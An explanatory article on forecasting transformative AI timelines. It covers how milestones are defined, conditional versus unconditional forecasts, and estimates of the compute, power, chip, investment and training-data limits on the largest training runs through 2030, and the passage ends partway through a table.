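# What limits timelines for transformative AI: compute, data or societal disruption

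## What a timeline forecast says and what can delay it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Much of the debate is about transformative AI, which would change the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Some forecasters extrapolate the growth of computing power, others survey researchers, and others project how quickly AI will take over the work of the companies that build it. Their dates run from 2027 to the next century. The dates differ partly because forecasters disagree about the technology, but also because they are predicting different events and only some of them allow for delays from wars, economic slumps and new laws.

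### The quantities behind the forecasts

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, puts OpenAI's GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ FLOP and the later GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, nearly seventy times as much. Forecasters rely on compute partly because they can count it. The research group Epoch AI points out that "data" and "algorithms" have no standard units.

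*Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that lets developers get the same result with less compute. According to Epoch AI, the study *AI and Efficiency* found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition fell by a factor of about 44 in the years after 2012.

*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. A training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with methods ten times as efficient as those of some reference year, counts as 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute. Measuring that gain in efficiency requires a measure of capability, to judge when two models are equally capable. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use effective compute in their own model, but they call the idea that one figure for training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught".

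*Time horizon* is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a finished AI model can complete with a stated reliability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours at 50% reliability. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates that the horizon doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. If it doubled every four months, a five-hour horizon would reach forty hours, a working week, within a year.

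It is much less clear how long a horizon an AI needs before it can replace people. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo had thought this would take a horizon of three years at 80% reliability, but cut the requirement to one year after seeing a single impressive new model.

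### Which event

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists at least six different things people mean by "timelines". They include the development of a system with particular abilities, its first large effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and human extinction. Even among forecasters who mean only the technology, definitions differ enough to move a date by decades.

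Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. The Industrial Revolution brought a similar change, raising growth from roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 to roughly 1% after 1850. World output now grows by 2–3% a year, so a tenfold increase would raise that to 20–30%. At 20%, the world economy doubles in just under four years. Because the definition assumes wide adoption, transformative AI could arrive while actual growth stays ordinary, if hospitals and building firms have yet to adopt the software. According to Epoch AI's summary, the report forecasts only when an AI project could obtain enough compute to train a transformative model, and Cotra's median estimate was about 2050.

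The foundation Open Philanthropy used a different test in a 2023 essay contest, which asked among other things for the probability of AGI (artificial general intelligence) by January 1, 2043. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) defined AGI as something like AI that developers can quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks" for about what a person would cost, or less. This definition depends on cost rather than economic growth, so a system that equalled the best engineers but cost ten thousand dollars an hour to run would not count. "Nearly all" valuable tasks would also seem to include plumbing and nursing, so a forecaster who reads the phrase literally has to consider progress in robotics. The contest also welcomed essays on related concepts, including transformative AI, so entrants could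 be predicting dates for different things.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, defines its milestones mostly by what AI can replace. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on two. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists once a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and so could automate all white-collar work. In November 2026 the group thought a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely to arrive in 2027, and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. A Superhuman AI Researcher could exist inside one laboratory while the world economy kept growing at 3%, so a forecast date for it can differ from Cotra's 2050 without either forecaster being wrong.

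Forecasters disagree about how far apart the two milestones are. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that the evidence behind the November forecast, a METR report on the pace of work at Anthropic, concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait for TED-AI often accept that this automation may come soon. They expect the next step to be slow because AI systems will need data from fields outside AI research, which may be hard to collect. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but does not claim to have settled the question. If it exists, the shortage a forecaster has to study also depends on which milestone they are forecasting.

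Survey forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues report a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, was 2047. The median for "full automation of labor" was 2116, sixty-nine years later. They explain the later date by the need to deploy the machines as well as build them. That may be part of the reason, but they also note that a change of framing can shift answers by ten to fifteen years within a single definition, so the gap is weak evidence about how long deployment would take.

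If a definition is loose, people can disagree about whether the event has already happened. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The commentator Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met that definition. Cotra, writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed and called for clearer milestones. Cotra has since proposed one, self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people to keep it going. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra calls this a late milestone but still thinks it is more likely than not within ten years.

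### Technical limits and disruptions

A technical limit is a shortage of compute, power, chips, data or ideas that would delay transformative AI even in a stable world. A disruption is a war, depression, pandemic, law or public reaction that delays AI development that was technically possible. A disruption that people choose in order to slow AI, such as a pause or a cap on research compute, is a deliberate slowdown.

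Most lists of what might delay transformative AI include both technical limits and disruptions. Sarma and colleagues name five possible causes of another "AI winter", a dormant period like those the field has been through before. Two are technical limits (a technical plateau and compute bottlenecks) and three are disruptions (tighter credit, public backlash and regulatory intervention). The two kinds are worth separating because they call for different evidence. An engineer can use factory plans and power grids to estimate fairly well how many chips will exist in 2030. A forecaster can't get the chance of a war from a growth curve, and has to rely on how often wars have happened and a judgement of present politics.

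A blockade of Taiwan could be classed as either a compute limit or a societal disruption. The island makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a blockade would delay AI by reducing the supply of compute, much as a shortage of factories would. It belongs with the disruptions because its cause is geopolitical, and the chips would have arrived in a stable world. Putting it there also helps forecasters avoid counting the same risk twice, which happens if they lower their estimate of compute growth to allow for Taiwan and then add a separate chance of war.

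Combining engineering delays and societal disruption in one estimate makes a forecast harder to interpret, even when nothing is counted twice. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, a response to Cotra's report, allows for wars, pandemics and economic disruption, which Cotra had not modelled, by changing the weights on Cotra's rival estimates of how much compute transformative AI needs. It then tells readers mostly to ignore the weights and look at the final distribution. That distribution may well be sensible, but readers can't tell from it how much of the delay comes from engineering and how much from disruption.

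### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

An unconditional forecast includes the chance of every kind of delay, while a conditional forecast assumes that some delays won't happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2035 if nothing interrupts development, and a 20% chance of an interruption long enough to rule that date out. The unconditional probability is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

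Many prominent forecasts are conditional to some degree. According to Epoch AI, Cotra's report leaves out outside events that could hamper development. Cotra argued that the report's calculation gives early dates too much probability, because unforeseen bottlenecks such as regulation could delay progress. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and improvement will continue on their present course.

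A government deciding whether to slow AI down needs a forecast of what would happen if it did nothing, so the forecast should not already include the government's likely response. But readers can mistake this kind of conditional forecast for an unconditional prediction. If a law delayed the technology by twenty years, a forecast that assumed no such law would not have been wrong, but anyone who had planned around its date would have prepared far too early.

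Forecasters themselves can lose track of whether their timelines allow for non-technical slowdowns. In January 2026, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* defined the group's "all-things-considered" forecasts as forecasts of what will happen in the world. By August, its members had noticed that they disagreed about what this meant. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that their supplementary materials had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, but that they had not thought much about it and some of them had explicitly assumed the opposite. They decided to make their future forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible.

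The November 2026 update still calls its forecasts "all-things-considered", although they assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". The label now seems to mean that the authors have corrected their model's output for things the model omits, such as unknown errors in the model itself, not that they have considered everything that could delay AI. The condition's earlier wording, "as fast as is technically feasible", would exclude a war or a depression as well as a pause, whereas the new wording excludes only a pause.

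In December 2026, in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar added a forecasting panel's estimates of deliberate slowdown to the November forecast. This made the median date for TED-AI seven to nine months later. The result is closer to an unconditional forecast, but the adjustment doesn't account for war, pandemic or economic collapse.

### Median or most likely year

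A timeline forecast spreads probability over many years, and any single date summarizes it. The newsletter Multiplier, roughly following Greenblatt's views, gives a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. The date with a 50% chance is called the median, and the single most likely year is called the mode.

In forecasts of AI timelines, the most likely year (the mode) usually comes before the median, because the event cannot be in the past but may be decades away. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 8% to 2030, and spreads the remaining 47% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, the year the cumulative probability passes 50%.

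*AI 2027* caused this kind of confusion. Its title gives the authors' most likely year when it was published in April 2025, but their medians were later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 while the group was writing, and other members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. When the group published a new model some months later, several newspapers, including The Guardian, compared the old most likely year with the new model's output and reported a long postponement. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, so counting from 2027 overstates the delay by a year.

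The newspapers had also reported a third kind of number, the date a model produces when every input is set to its median value. The AI Futures Project warns that this date can differ significantly from the median of many simulated runs. The two can differ when a model involves a lot of multiplication and feedback.

### Questions to ask of a published date

1. *Which event?* A name such as "AGI" is not enough. There should be some observation that would settle whether the event has happened.
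2. *Which assumptions?* "No slowdown" may cover every kind of delay or only a deliberate one, and the condition is often in a footnote or an appendix.
3. *Median or most likely year?* An old date and a new one are comparable only if they are the same statistic for the same event.
4. *Which limit sets the date?* This is the shortage or disruption whose removal would bring the date forward. In Cotra's calculation it is compute. For someone who expects AI research to be automated soon and TED-AI much later, it may be data.

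Forecasters state their answer to the fourth question least often, and two who agree on everything else can still differ on it. Both may predict 2035, one because they expect shortages of chips and power until then, and the other because they expect the technology to be ready in 2030 but governments to delay it for five years. Many new chip factories would bring the first forecaster's date forward but not the second's.

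## Estimating how much computing power will be available for training

Developers have increased the compute used in their largest training runs four- to fivefold every year. Many forecasts of transformative AI assume that this growth will continue, so they depend on how long it physically can. In August 2024, Epoch AI examined the supplies that a much larger run would need and concluded that a developer could probably carry out a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

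Electric power, chips and training data (the subject of the next section) might each run short. For each one, Epoch estimated the supply in 2030, the share one developer could devote to a single training run, and how many FLOP that share would allow. The input that allows the fewest FLOP sets the limit. Epoch separately calculated the "latency wall", a limit on how fast a cluster of any size can train a model. Each result is a range with an 80% chance of containing the true value.

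The number of floating-point operations (FLOP) available for training is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their speed and running time. The usual unit for counting chips is the H100, an Nvidia chip that performs up to 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so Epoch assumes they achieve 40% of that speed. Sixteen million H100s running for six months would then perform about 2 × 10²⁹ operations. Newer chips are faster, so forecasters count them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match their combined speed.

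### Power

Epoch's power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each chip draws 700 watts at full load, but servers, networking and cooling bring the total to about 1,700 watts per chip, or 27 megawatts (MW) for the cluster. If training compute grew 4.1 times a year for six years, the largest run of 2030 would use about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B did.

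Power demand would grow much less than that. Chips had been doing 28% more computation per watt each year, which compounds to a factor of about 4 by 2030. Epoch also expected developers to switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which would halve the power needed. Training runs had been getting 20% longer each year, so by 2030 they would be about three times as long and need only a third as many chips at once. Together, these changes would cut power demand by a factor of 24 (4 × 2 × 3), so a run with 5,000 times the computation would need only about 200 times Llama's 27 MW, or roughly 6 gigawatts (GW). At the time, all the data centers in the United States used about 20 GW on average.

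A single campus would probably be slightly too small for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which would take more than 300 days even at 5 GW. Epoch thought campuses of 1 to 5 GW were likely by 2030, since Amazon already had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning a campus of up to 5 GW. Campuses of that size would allow runs of 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

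A developer could get more power by spreading a training run over several sites. US data centers had a capacity of about 40 GW, which would reach about 90 GW by 2030 if it grew 15% a year. Epoch expected ordinary internet and cloud services to take 60 GW of this, leaving 30 GW for AI. It guessed that the best-supplied company would have a third of the AI capacity and could put 80% of its share, about 8 GW, into one run. Because all these numbers are uncertain, the estimate ranges from 2 to 45 GW, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

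Distant sites must exchange results at every model update. To test whether this would slow training too much, Epoch considered an 11,000 km loop of optical fibre joining the main US data center hubs. Signals would take 110 milliseconds per update, allowing 240 million updates in 300 days and a training run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Link capacity is a tighter limit, at 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, but extra fibre costs little compared with the chips.

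### Chips

In 2024 TSMC, Taiwan's main manufacturer of AI chips, had plenty of capacity to make the processors. Two million H100s would have used about 5% of its output of that generation of silicon. The shortages were in high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy, and in advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a finished chip.

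Epoch projected from manufacturers' expansion plans that production of AI chips would grow by 30% to 100% a year. It then estimated how many chips a single training run could use, given the share one developer could get. The median estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and the range was 20 million to 400 million, enough for 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

### The latency wall

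More chips and power cannot speed up training indefinitely, because some of the work has to happen in order. A language model consists of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before. In training, a batch of text passes forward through all the layers to produce predictions and then backward to produce corrections. The computer then updates the model, and the next batch normally has to wait for that update. Extra chips can share the work within a layer, but they then have to exchange results, and each exchange takes some minimum time. So:

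minimum training time = delay per layer × number of layers × number of batches

Larger models have more layers and need more data, so the last two terms both grow. Developers can reduce the number of batches by putting more text into each one, but beyond a certain batch size, extra text barely improves the update.

Epoch finds that the largest model a developer could train in nine months would have about 700 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and take about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. In its example, one matrix multiplication takes at least 13.7 microseconds on a server with eight chips, mostly to exchange results. Each layer needs eight multiplications per batch, counting the forward and backward passes, which take about 110 microseconds in total. Epoch rounds this up to 120. It assumes batches of 60 million tokens (words or pieces of words), the size that GPT-4 is rumoured to have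 reached. The model would need about 230 million such batches, so a nine-month run leaves a tenth of a second for each, enough for about 850 layers.

Real runs of that size would need many servers, and signals between servers are slower. A delay of 400 microseconds per layer lowers the limit to about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, but larger models can probably use larger batches, which raises the limit again. Epoch's final range is 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² FLOP. The bottom of that range is fifteen times the size of the run Epoch expects to be feasible in 2030. If training compute grew fourfold each year, it would reach that level two years later.

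### The combined estimate

| Limit | What one run could use in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 GW | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Latency | any number of chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Power is the tightest limit, followed by chips. The headline estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is near the top of the range for training at one campus but well inside the range for training across several, so it depends a good deal on developers linking their sites. Epoch thought power might still be easier to expand than chip production, because the energy industry is less concentrated and the United States added 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010.

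### Estimates from 2025

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, extrapolates the trends and estimates that the largest training run in 2030 would use about 10²⁹ FLOP and draw about 10 GW. That is half the compute of the earlier estimate but nearly twice the power. The length of runs probably explains most of the difference. The 2024 calculation assumed that runs would become three times as long, but by 2025 frontier runs seemed to have settled at around two months. A developer that trains for too long risks losing to a rival who starts later with better chips and methods. Without the longer runs, and with half the compute, the Llama calculation becomes 2,500 ÷ 8 × 27 MW, or about 8 GW.

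*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a study by Epoch and the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the electricity industry, reached a similar conclusion. It estimates growth in power demand by dividing the growth in compute by the growth in run length and in energy efficiency. If compute grows fourfold a year, runs get 26% longer and chips get 40% more efficient, power demand grows by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.26 ÷ 1.4, or 2.27, each year. The study puts the power demand of the largest runs at 100–150 MW in 2025 and projects that it will reach 1–2 GW by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030. It includes the caveat that the factors affect one another. For instance, if chips become more efficient, developers may use them to train larger models instead of using less power.

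EPRI also expected the power capacity of AI data centers in the United States to grow from 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030, well above the 30 GW in Epoch's earlier estimate. If one training run could still use 26% of that capacity, it would have 13 GW.

But 26% looks high compared with what developers actually do. The estimate is based on a developer spending 80% of its compute on training, which would follow if serving last year's model took as much compute as training it did, and this year's model took four times as much to train. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers. According to Epoch AI, a frontier training run in 2025 used only about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity.

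Developers can make training runs grow faster than the supply of chips, but only for a few years. Training compute was growing 4–5 times a year and installed capacity 2.3 times. If runs stay the same length, fourfold growth would raise the largest run's share of capacity from 2.5% in 2025 to 40% in 2030, and fivefold growth would push it past 100%. Companies' total computing power faces the same limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. OpenAI can keep growing faster than the world's stock only by taking a larger share of it. Unless chip production speeds up, growth in training compute will have to slow to roughly that of installed capacity around the end of the decade.

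### Chips and data centers in late 2026

Chip production has grown quickly enough to keep Epoch's 2030 figures achievable. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. The data did not yet include Nvidia's new Rubin chips, so part of any recent slowing may be a temporary dip between chip generations. Epoch AI estimates on its *AI chips* page that shipments of Google's chips through its supplier Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

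The world's stock of AI chips had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch estimated in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would require a world stock of close to 100 million H100-equivalents, with one developer using a fifth of it for six months. If the stock keeps growing at the latest rate of 2.6 times a year, it would reach that level in early 2028. Even at 1.6 times a year, it would do so by early 2030. Runs lasting two months would need three times as many chips, which leaves a much thinner margin.

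Capacity for running AI agents has grown faster than raw computing power. Epoch AI estimates that it rose 4.6-fold in a year, on an index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. This matters for training because developers increasingly have models generate their own practice material, which is much the same work as serving customers. But using 4.6 instead of 2.6 in a forecast of training FLOP would be a mistake, because the index doesn't measure arithmetic speed alone.

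The largest sites have now reached the bottom of the range that Epoch AI gave for 2030. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW for its computers alone. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis had 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Colossus 2 still leads in computing power, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's schedule of sites.

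If SpaceXAI used all of Colossus 2 for a two-month run at 40% of peak speed, it would get about 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is nine times as much as the largest known run, for Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. Reaching 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 would then take growth of about 2.2 times a year, and reaching 2 × 10²⁹ would take about 2.6 times a year. Both rates are far below the historical four to five times a year, and close to the current growth in chip sales.

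Growth in the computing power of the largest single site may soon slow. The record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that pace it would reach about 6.5 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. The largest site on Epoch AI's schedule for that month, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million, and no large increase is scheduled before October 2027, though developers may have plans that Epoch has not found. The scheduled sites would still be enough for the training run that Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* projected for late 2027, which would use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. If these sites were delayed by a few months, developers would have to link sites to stay on trend.

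### Which shortage matters most now

Chips now seem to limit total compute, while power limits how quickly a developer can concentrate it in one place. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (November 2026) notes that demand for chips still exceeds supply.

The component in shortest supply has changed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* identifies advanced packaging as the main shortage of late 2024 and early 2025. That shortage has since eased. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, an analyst newsletter, cites a projection that TSMC's packaging shortfall would narrow from about 20% to 10% during 2026. The memory shortage is harder to relieve. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. These companies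 can get more processors by outbidding phone makers, but other buyers have very little high-bandwidth memory for them to bid away. To increase the supply, memory makers have to build new lines or convert those that make ordinary memory. Memory is therefore the most likely limit on chip output now, though the evidence is indirect.

Arranging a grid connection takes longer than arranging chip deliveries. In 2024 Epoch AI found that new US power plants waited about five years on average to connect to the grid, and that transmission lines typically took ten years to complete. Local opposition can lengthen these waits, which developers have partly avoided by generating their own electricity. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* estimates that the generating equipment for Colossus 2 could support about 900 MW of computing, nearly the site's whole load. Gas turbines let a company build its first gigawatt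 without waiting for the grid, but a 10 GW training run would need ten times as much power, and companies also have to wait for turbines and pipelines.

Serving customers also takes chips that could be used for training. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts a shortage soon if this continues, especially for agents working on long tasks. In a shortage, a developer could earn more by renting out a cluster than by training on it.

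These constraints have not stopped the leading developers yet. METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026 and found no clear bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms over the next twelve months, according to the website Globaia. The assessment covers one well-funded company for one year, and METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times before reaching this conclusion.

### Why larger clusters take longer

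In another analysis, Epoch AI argues that compute growth will slow even where the supplies could exist, because the lead time between planning a new model and deploying it will get longer. A developer can rent a cluster that costs a few million dollars within days, but for one that costs hundreds of billions, someone first has to build the factories that make its chips.

| Main task | Compute investment | Lead time |
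|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Long lead times slow investment. Nobody knows what a much larger model will earn, so investors tend to fund a scale-up in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and look at the returns from each stage before funding the next. If a stage takes three years instead of one to yield a product, the next decision comes two years later.

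Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. A straight line through the midpoints of the table gives the same figure, but much of the slope comes from the last row. Between $30 million and $30 billion, a thousandfold increase, the lead time grows from nothing to about two years, or eight months per tenfold increase. The step from $30 billion to $300 billion then adds two and a half years. Epoch's article is inconsistent, starting with a year per tenfold increase but later referring to four months "instead of 8 months". Eight months seems about right for clusters that existing factories can supply, but even a year is too little for clusters that need new factories.

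The article's main example is a trillion-dollar cluster. OpenAI's growth rate at the time (2.2 times a year from $15 billion) would have produced one around 2030, but Epoch says longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so adding one year of delay for each would give only about 2032. Epoch gets a later date by letting the delays accumulate from stage to stage. That is reasonable if investors wait for results before ordering the next cluster, but much less so if they order it before the last one is finished.

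So far developers have not waited much. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that compute spending was growing 3 times a year at OpenAI and 4 times at Anthropic. Both rates are faster than the 2.2 times a year from which the lead-time article expected growth to slow. Developers have also beaten the usual construction times: the first Colossus cluster took 122 days. The gap in the schedule of new sites before October 2027 may be an early sign of longer lead times. These would not show up in spending figures alone, since companies pay for much of a cluster before it works.

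### What investors will pay for

The discussion so far covers what companies could build. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI deliberately left open whether anyone would pay for it, and a year later it called investment a key uncertainty.

Most of the money goes to chips, and electricity is a small part of the cost. Epoch AI calculated that funding and running its own gas plants would add about 20% to what a developer pays for H100s, or about 40% with the more efficient chips of 2030. A power shortage would therefore mainly mean waiting for equipment and permits.

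In mid-2026, Epoch AI put New Carlisle at $35 billion for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 each. At that price, the 16 million needed for the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run would cost roughly $800 billion. If computing power per dollar keeps improving by its average of 1.3 times a year, the cost would fall to about $280 billion by 2030. Finishing the run in two months instead of six would triple the cost.

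Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute, so $280 billion is seven years' worth at the present rate. If the budget tripled every year, it would pass $280 billion in under two years. If it doubled every year, that would take almost three years, and if it grew 1.5 times a year, almost five, in 2031. The budget also has to cover experiments and serving customers, so these dates are optimistic for a single training cluster.

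Revenue has supported the growth up to now. Epoch AI reports that leading developers' revenue was growing about threefold a year and would exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 if that continued. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so AI that could do even a small part of their work would justify a cluster at this price. But investors have to pay for the cluster years before they find out whether AI can do that work. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page projected in June 2026 that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, the companies would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares, which would make compute growth more vulnerable to a market crash.

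Forecasters should estimate the physical limit on training compute separately from the chance that a developer will pay for a run that large. For 2030, a reasonable central estimate of the physical limit is 10²⁹ to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with a range at least ten times wider. Bad news about AI revenue should lower only the chance of funding, while news that memory factories are running a year late should lower only the estimate of the physical limit.

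## Estimating whether training data will run out

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens if its developer followed the usual rule for sizing a model. The largest datasets that Epoch AI knew of in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens of public text and code. People write both far too slowly to keep up with the growth in computing power.

### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate how much text is on the web pages that search engines index. In the 2024 revision of the paper, they multiply three quantities:

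tokens = number of pages × bytes of text per page × tokens per byte

Google's index has about 250 billion pages, an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. That makes about 440 trillion tokens. All three figures are uncertain, so the researchers simulated the calculation with a range of values for each. The median came out at 510 trillion, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. A token is about 0.8 of an English word, so 500 trillion tokens is roughly 400 trillion words. (Epoch AI's summary gives the stock as 500 trillion words, but its calculation uses tokens.)

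Epoch AI expects this stock to grow by about 7% a year, or 50% by 2030. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that training datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, while Epoch AI estimates 3.7-fold. Paying people to write more would hardly help. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Social media posts and private messages could bring the total to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but rival companies hold this text, it is probably of lower quality, and training on it would violate users' privacy. Even if a developer could use it all, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that it would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half.

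Developers also get better models by discarding most web text. Villalobos and colleagues think that 10–40% of it is usable once duplicates are removed. But developers can train on the same text several times. The model learns less from each pass, and they assume that repetition is worth at most as much as having five times the data. In Epoch AI's median estimate, the two adjustments cancel out, because developers keep a fifth of the text and get five times the value from it. That leaves the equivalent of 500 trillion tokens.

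### Images, video and audio

The internet has roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Epoch AI assumes that an image or a second of video will be worth about 22 tokens, which adds some 400 trillion tokens. That estimate is a guess within a range of 2 to 290, and some current models use 1,024 tokens per image. Audio adds perhaps 50–100 trillion more tokens.

Epoch AI says that adding images and video would allow training runs ten times larger than text alone would. Runs that large would require about three times as much data, but by Epoch AI's own central estimates, images and video would not quite double the stock, allowing runs only a little over three times as large. It is also unclear how much a model learns about law or programming from video. In 2025 Epoch AI noted that models still did worse on simple questions about pictures than on harder questions in text.

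Allowing for all these uncertainties, Epoch AI estimates that developers will have between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens in 2030 (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). The top of the range requires every assumption to be generous. In Epoch's example, the web holds 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion of images and video, the total doubles by 2030, and developers keep a fifth of it and train on it ten times with no loss of value.

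### Converting tokens to FLOP

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. A 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues found that a given amount of compute goes furthest with about 20 tokens per parameter. Then N is D ÷ 20, and:

C = 6 × (D ÷ 20) × D = 0.3 × D²

For a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, D is the square root of 2 × 10²⁹ ÷ 0.3, or about 820 trillion tokens, and the model has 41 trillion parameters. For Epoch AI's range of tokens, the same formula gives roughly 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Because compute rises with the square of the data, the data needed only doubles each year if compute grows fourfold.

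If the text stock grows by half, it will reach about 750 trillion tokens in 2030, enough for 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Text alone would therefore nearly supply the largest run that chips and power are likely to allow. But this result depends heavily on the ratio of tokens to parameters:

| Type of model | Tokens per parameter | Tokens needed for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
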